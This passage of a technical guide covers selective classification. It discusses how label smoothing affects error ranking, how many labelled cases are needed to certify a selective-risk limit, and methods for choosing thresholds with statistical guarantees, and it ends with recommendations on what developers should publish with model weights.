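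4. If the model still falls short, retrain it without the suspect ingredient. First look at its most confident errors, because some may be labelling mistakes. Change one ingredient at a time, use several random seeds, and choose the checkpoint by its cost or selective risk at the operating point. Someone who can't retrain can look for a released model with a plainer recipe.
5. Consider an ensemble if the remaining errors are expensive enough. If an ensemble lowered model B's selective risk from 2% to 1.5% at the same coverage, it would save 0.3 per case, so it would be worthwhile if the extra computing cost less than that.
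6. Test the complete system on data that resemble its deployment, including the kinds of input it will handle worst.

The last step can reveal harm that looks smaller on ordinary test data. When Xia and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on photographs mixed with sketches, label smoothing at the usual level of 0.1 raised the number of accepted errors from 94 to 174 among the photographs and from 74 to 296 among the sketches.

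Even a change in the mix of familiar cases can matter. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a system for diagnosing MRI scans whose developers calibrate it on equal numbers of infants and adults, although 95% of its real patients are adults. The developers can correct for this by giving each infant's scan a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9, but only if they know the real proportions and the scans are otherwise similar.

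### How much data a strict limit needs

A low error rate on a small test set is weak evidence that a system meets a strict limit. Suppose a threshold, fixed in advance, accepts $m$ test cases and all the answers are right. If the true selective risk were $b$, this would happen with probability $(1-b)^m$. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, $m$ must be large enough that

$$0.99^m \le 0.05$$

which requires 299 accepted cases. If some answers are wrong, Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial version of the same calculation. With $k$ errors, the upper bound $b$ on the risk at confidence $1-\delta$ solves

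$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The table gives the smallest number of accepted cases that supports each limit at 95% confidence.

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted cases without an error.

These figures count only accepted cases. Getting 299 accepted cases takes about 750 labelled cases at 40% coverage and about 3,000 at 10%. A good model can also fail the test by chance. If its true selective risk is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 cases. A practitioner should therefore plan for several hundred more cases than the minimum.

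The cases must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one video don't count as 300 cases, because a model that misreads one frame will probably misread the next.

Estimating the risk accurately can take much more data than showing that it is below a limit. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a 2026 paper on scientific reasoning with abstention, uses Hoeffding's inequality to show why estimates become unstable at low coverage. By this bound, about 18,400 accepted cases are enough to estimate selective risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The bound holds for any error rate, so it overstates the number of cases needed when errors are rare. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer the exact binomial calculation for this reason.

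### Thresholds with a guarantee

People usually try many thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most cases within the limit. This favours thresholds that happened to do well on that sample, so the calculation for a single fixed threshold no longer applies.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for testing several thresholds by requiring more confidence at each step of a binary search. It starts with a threshold in the middle of the ranked cases, then tries a looser one if the bound on the error rate meets the limit and a stricter one if it doesn't. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps, so an overall failure probability of 5% leaves about 0.4% for each step. A 1% error limit then requires at least 554 accepted cases without an error, compared with 299 for a single threshold. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed a top-5 error of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost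 60% of the time.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how the number of labelled cases affects the result. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used separate images to train the network, choose the checkpoint, fit the confidence scores, set the threshold and run the final test. The limit was 5%, with 95% confidence across all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. The table compares the MSP with a score combining the MSP, the entropy of the probabilities and the distance between an image's features and those typical of its predicted class.

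| Images for setting the threshold | Coverage with the MSP | Coverage with the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | No threshold qualified |
| 500 | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

The combined score ranked errors worse than the MSP did, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.923, and the disadvantage was greatest when labels were scarce. These results come from one training run on one dataset, so they are weak evidence about whether feature distances help in general.

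With 1,000 images, the chosen MSP threshold accepted 845, and the model misclassified 15 of those. The guaranteed upper bound on the risk was 4.04%, and the error rate among accepted test images was 2.06%. The bound is much higher than the observed rate mainly because it has to hold for all 315 combinations at once. Under the same scheme, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% would require at least 871 accepted images with no errors.

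Two methods avoid most of this penalty. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on checking mathematical answers, describes choosing the threshold on one set of data and certifying only that threshold on another. For a 1% limit, this lowers the minimum back to 299 accepted cases. Angelopoulos and Bates instead start with a strict threshold and loosen it step by step, stopping before the upper bound first exceeds the limit. Because the order of the tests is fixed, they don't need to divide the failure probability among the tests. The starting threshold must accept enough cases to have a chance of passing.

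Other methods offer a weaker guarantee in return for higher coverage. The method in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) controls the error rate on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. With 1,000 ImageNet images and a target accuracy of 90%, the basic version was slightly below the target, and a version with a small safety correction was slightly above it. The stricter method of Angelopoulos and Bates was much more conservative. *LEC* (2025) also gives an average guarantee, which is vacuous if the threshold accepts nothing. Someone who will calibrate one system once and then rely on it has more reason to want the stricter guarantee.

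A system can meet a guaranteed limit on selective risk without being useful, because its threshold may refer nearly every case. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by bounding selective risk together with the share of accepted cases and the overall benefit of deployment.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same source. They apply only to the exact system tested, so a new checkpoint, a new confidence score or a change in image processing requires recalibration. They also hold only on average over all accepted cases. Angelopoulos and Bates point out, for a related method, that an overall guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group of people. Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this, but each group then needs enough labelled cases.

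### When label smoothing is still reasonable

Label smoothing is a reasonable choice when the system must answer every case or users will refer only a few, because its small gain in accuracy can then outweigh its weaker uncertainty ranking.

Label smoothing can also be reasonable at lower coverage if users can see all the logits and a repair works on their own data. Xia and colleagues strongly recommend logit normalisation for smoothed models, and note that smoothing followed by normalisation is considerably simpler to implement than most training methods designed for selective classification.

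The case for smoothing is weak if a service will return only the MSP, because its users can't correct the score. It is also weak for a two-class classifier, because logit normalisation can't rank its predictions. If the model must meet a strict error limit or handle unfamiliar data, a developer should train a matched model without smoothing before choosing the smoothed one. If the only purpose of smoothing is to improve calibration, temperature scaling is a better option.

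### What to publish with model weights

Developers could spare users much of this work by publishing more than an accuracy figure, most usefully the logits and correct labels for a public test set. Anyone could then draw the risk-coverage curve, try a repair or calculate a measure that the developers hadn't considered. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, the logits take up about 200 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

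Developers should document every part of the training pipeline that changes the training targets, including default settings, and how they chose the checkpoint. They should report coverage at a few error limits, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, with the number of accepted cases and errors behind each figure. If another confidence score works better than the MSP, they should name it, give its settings and identify the data they used to tune it.

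A company that doesn't want to release its logits can still return a better confidence score, such as the logit margin, with each answer. Developers who have already trained versions with and without label smoothing could release both, since a user who refers doubtful cases may prefer the less accurate version.
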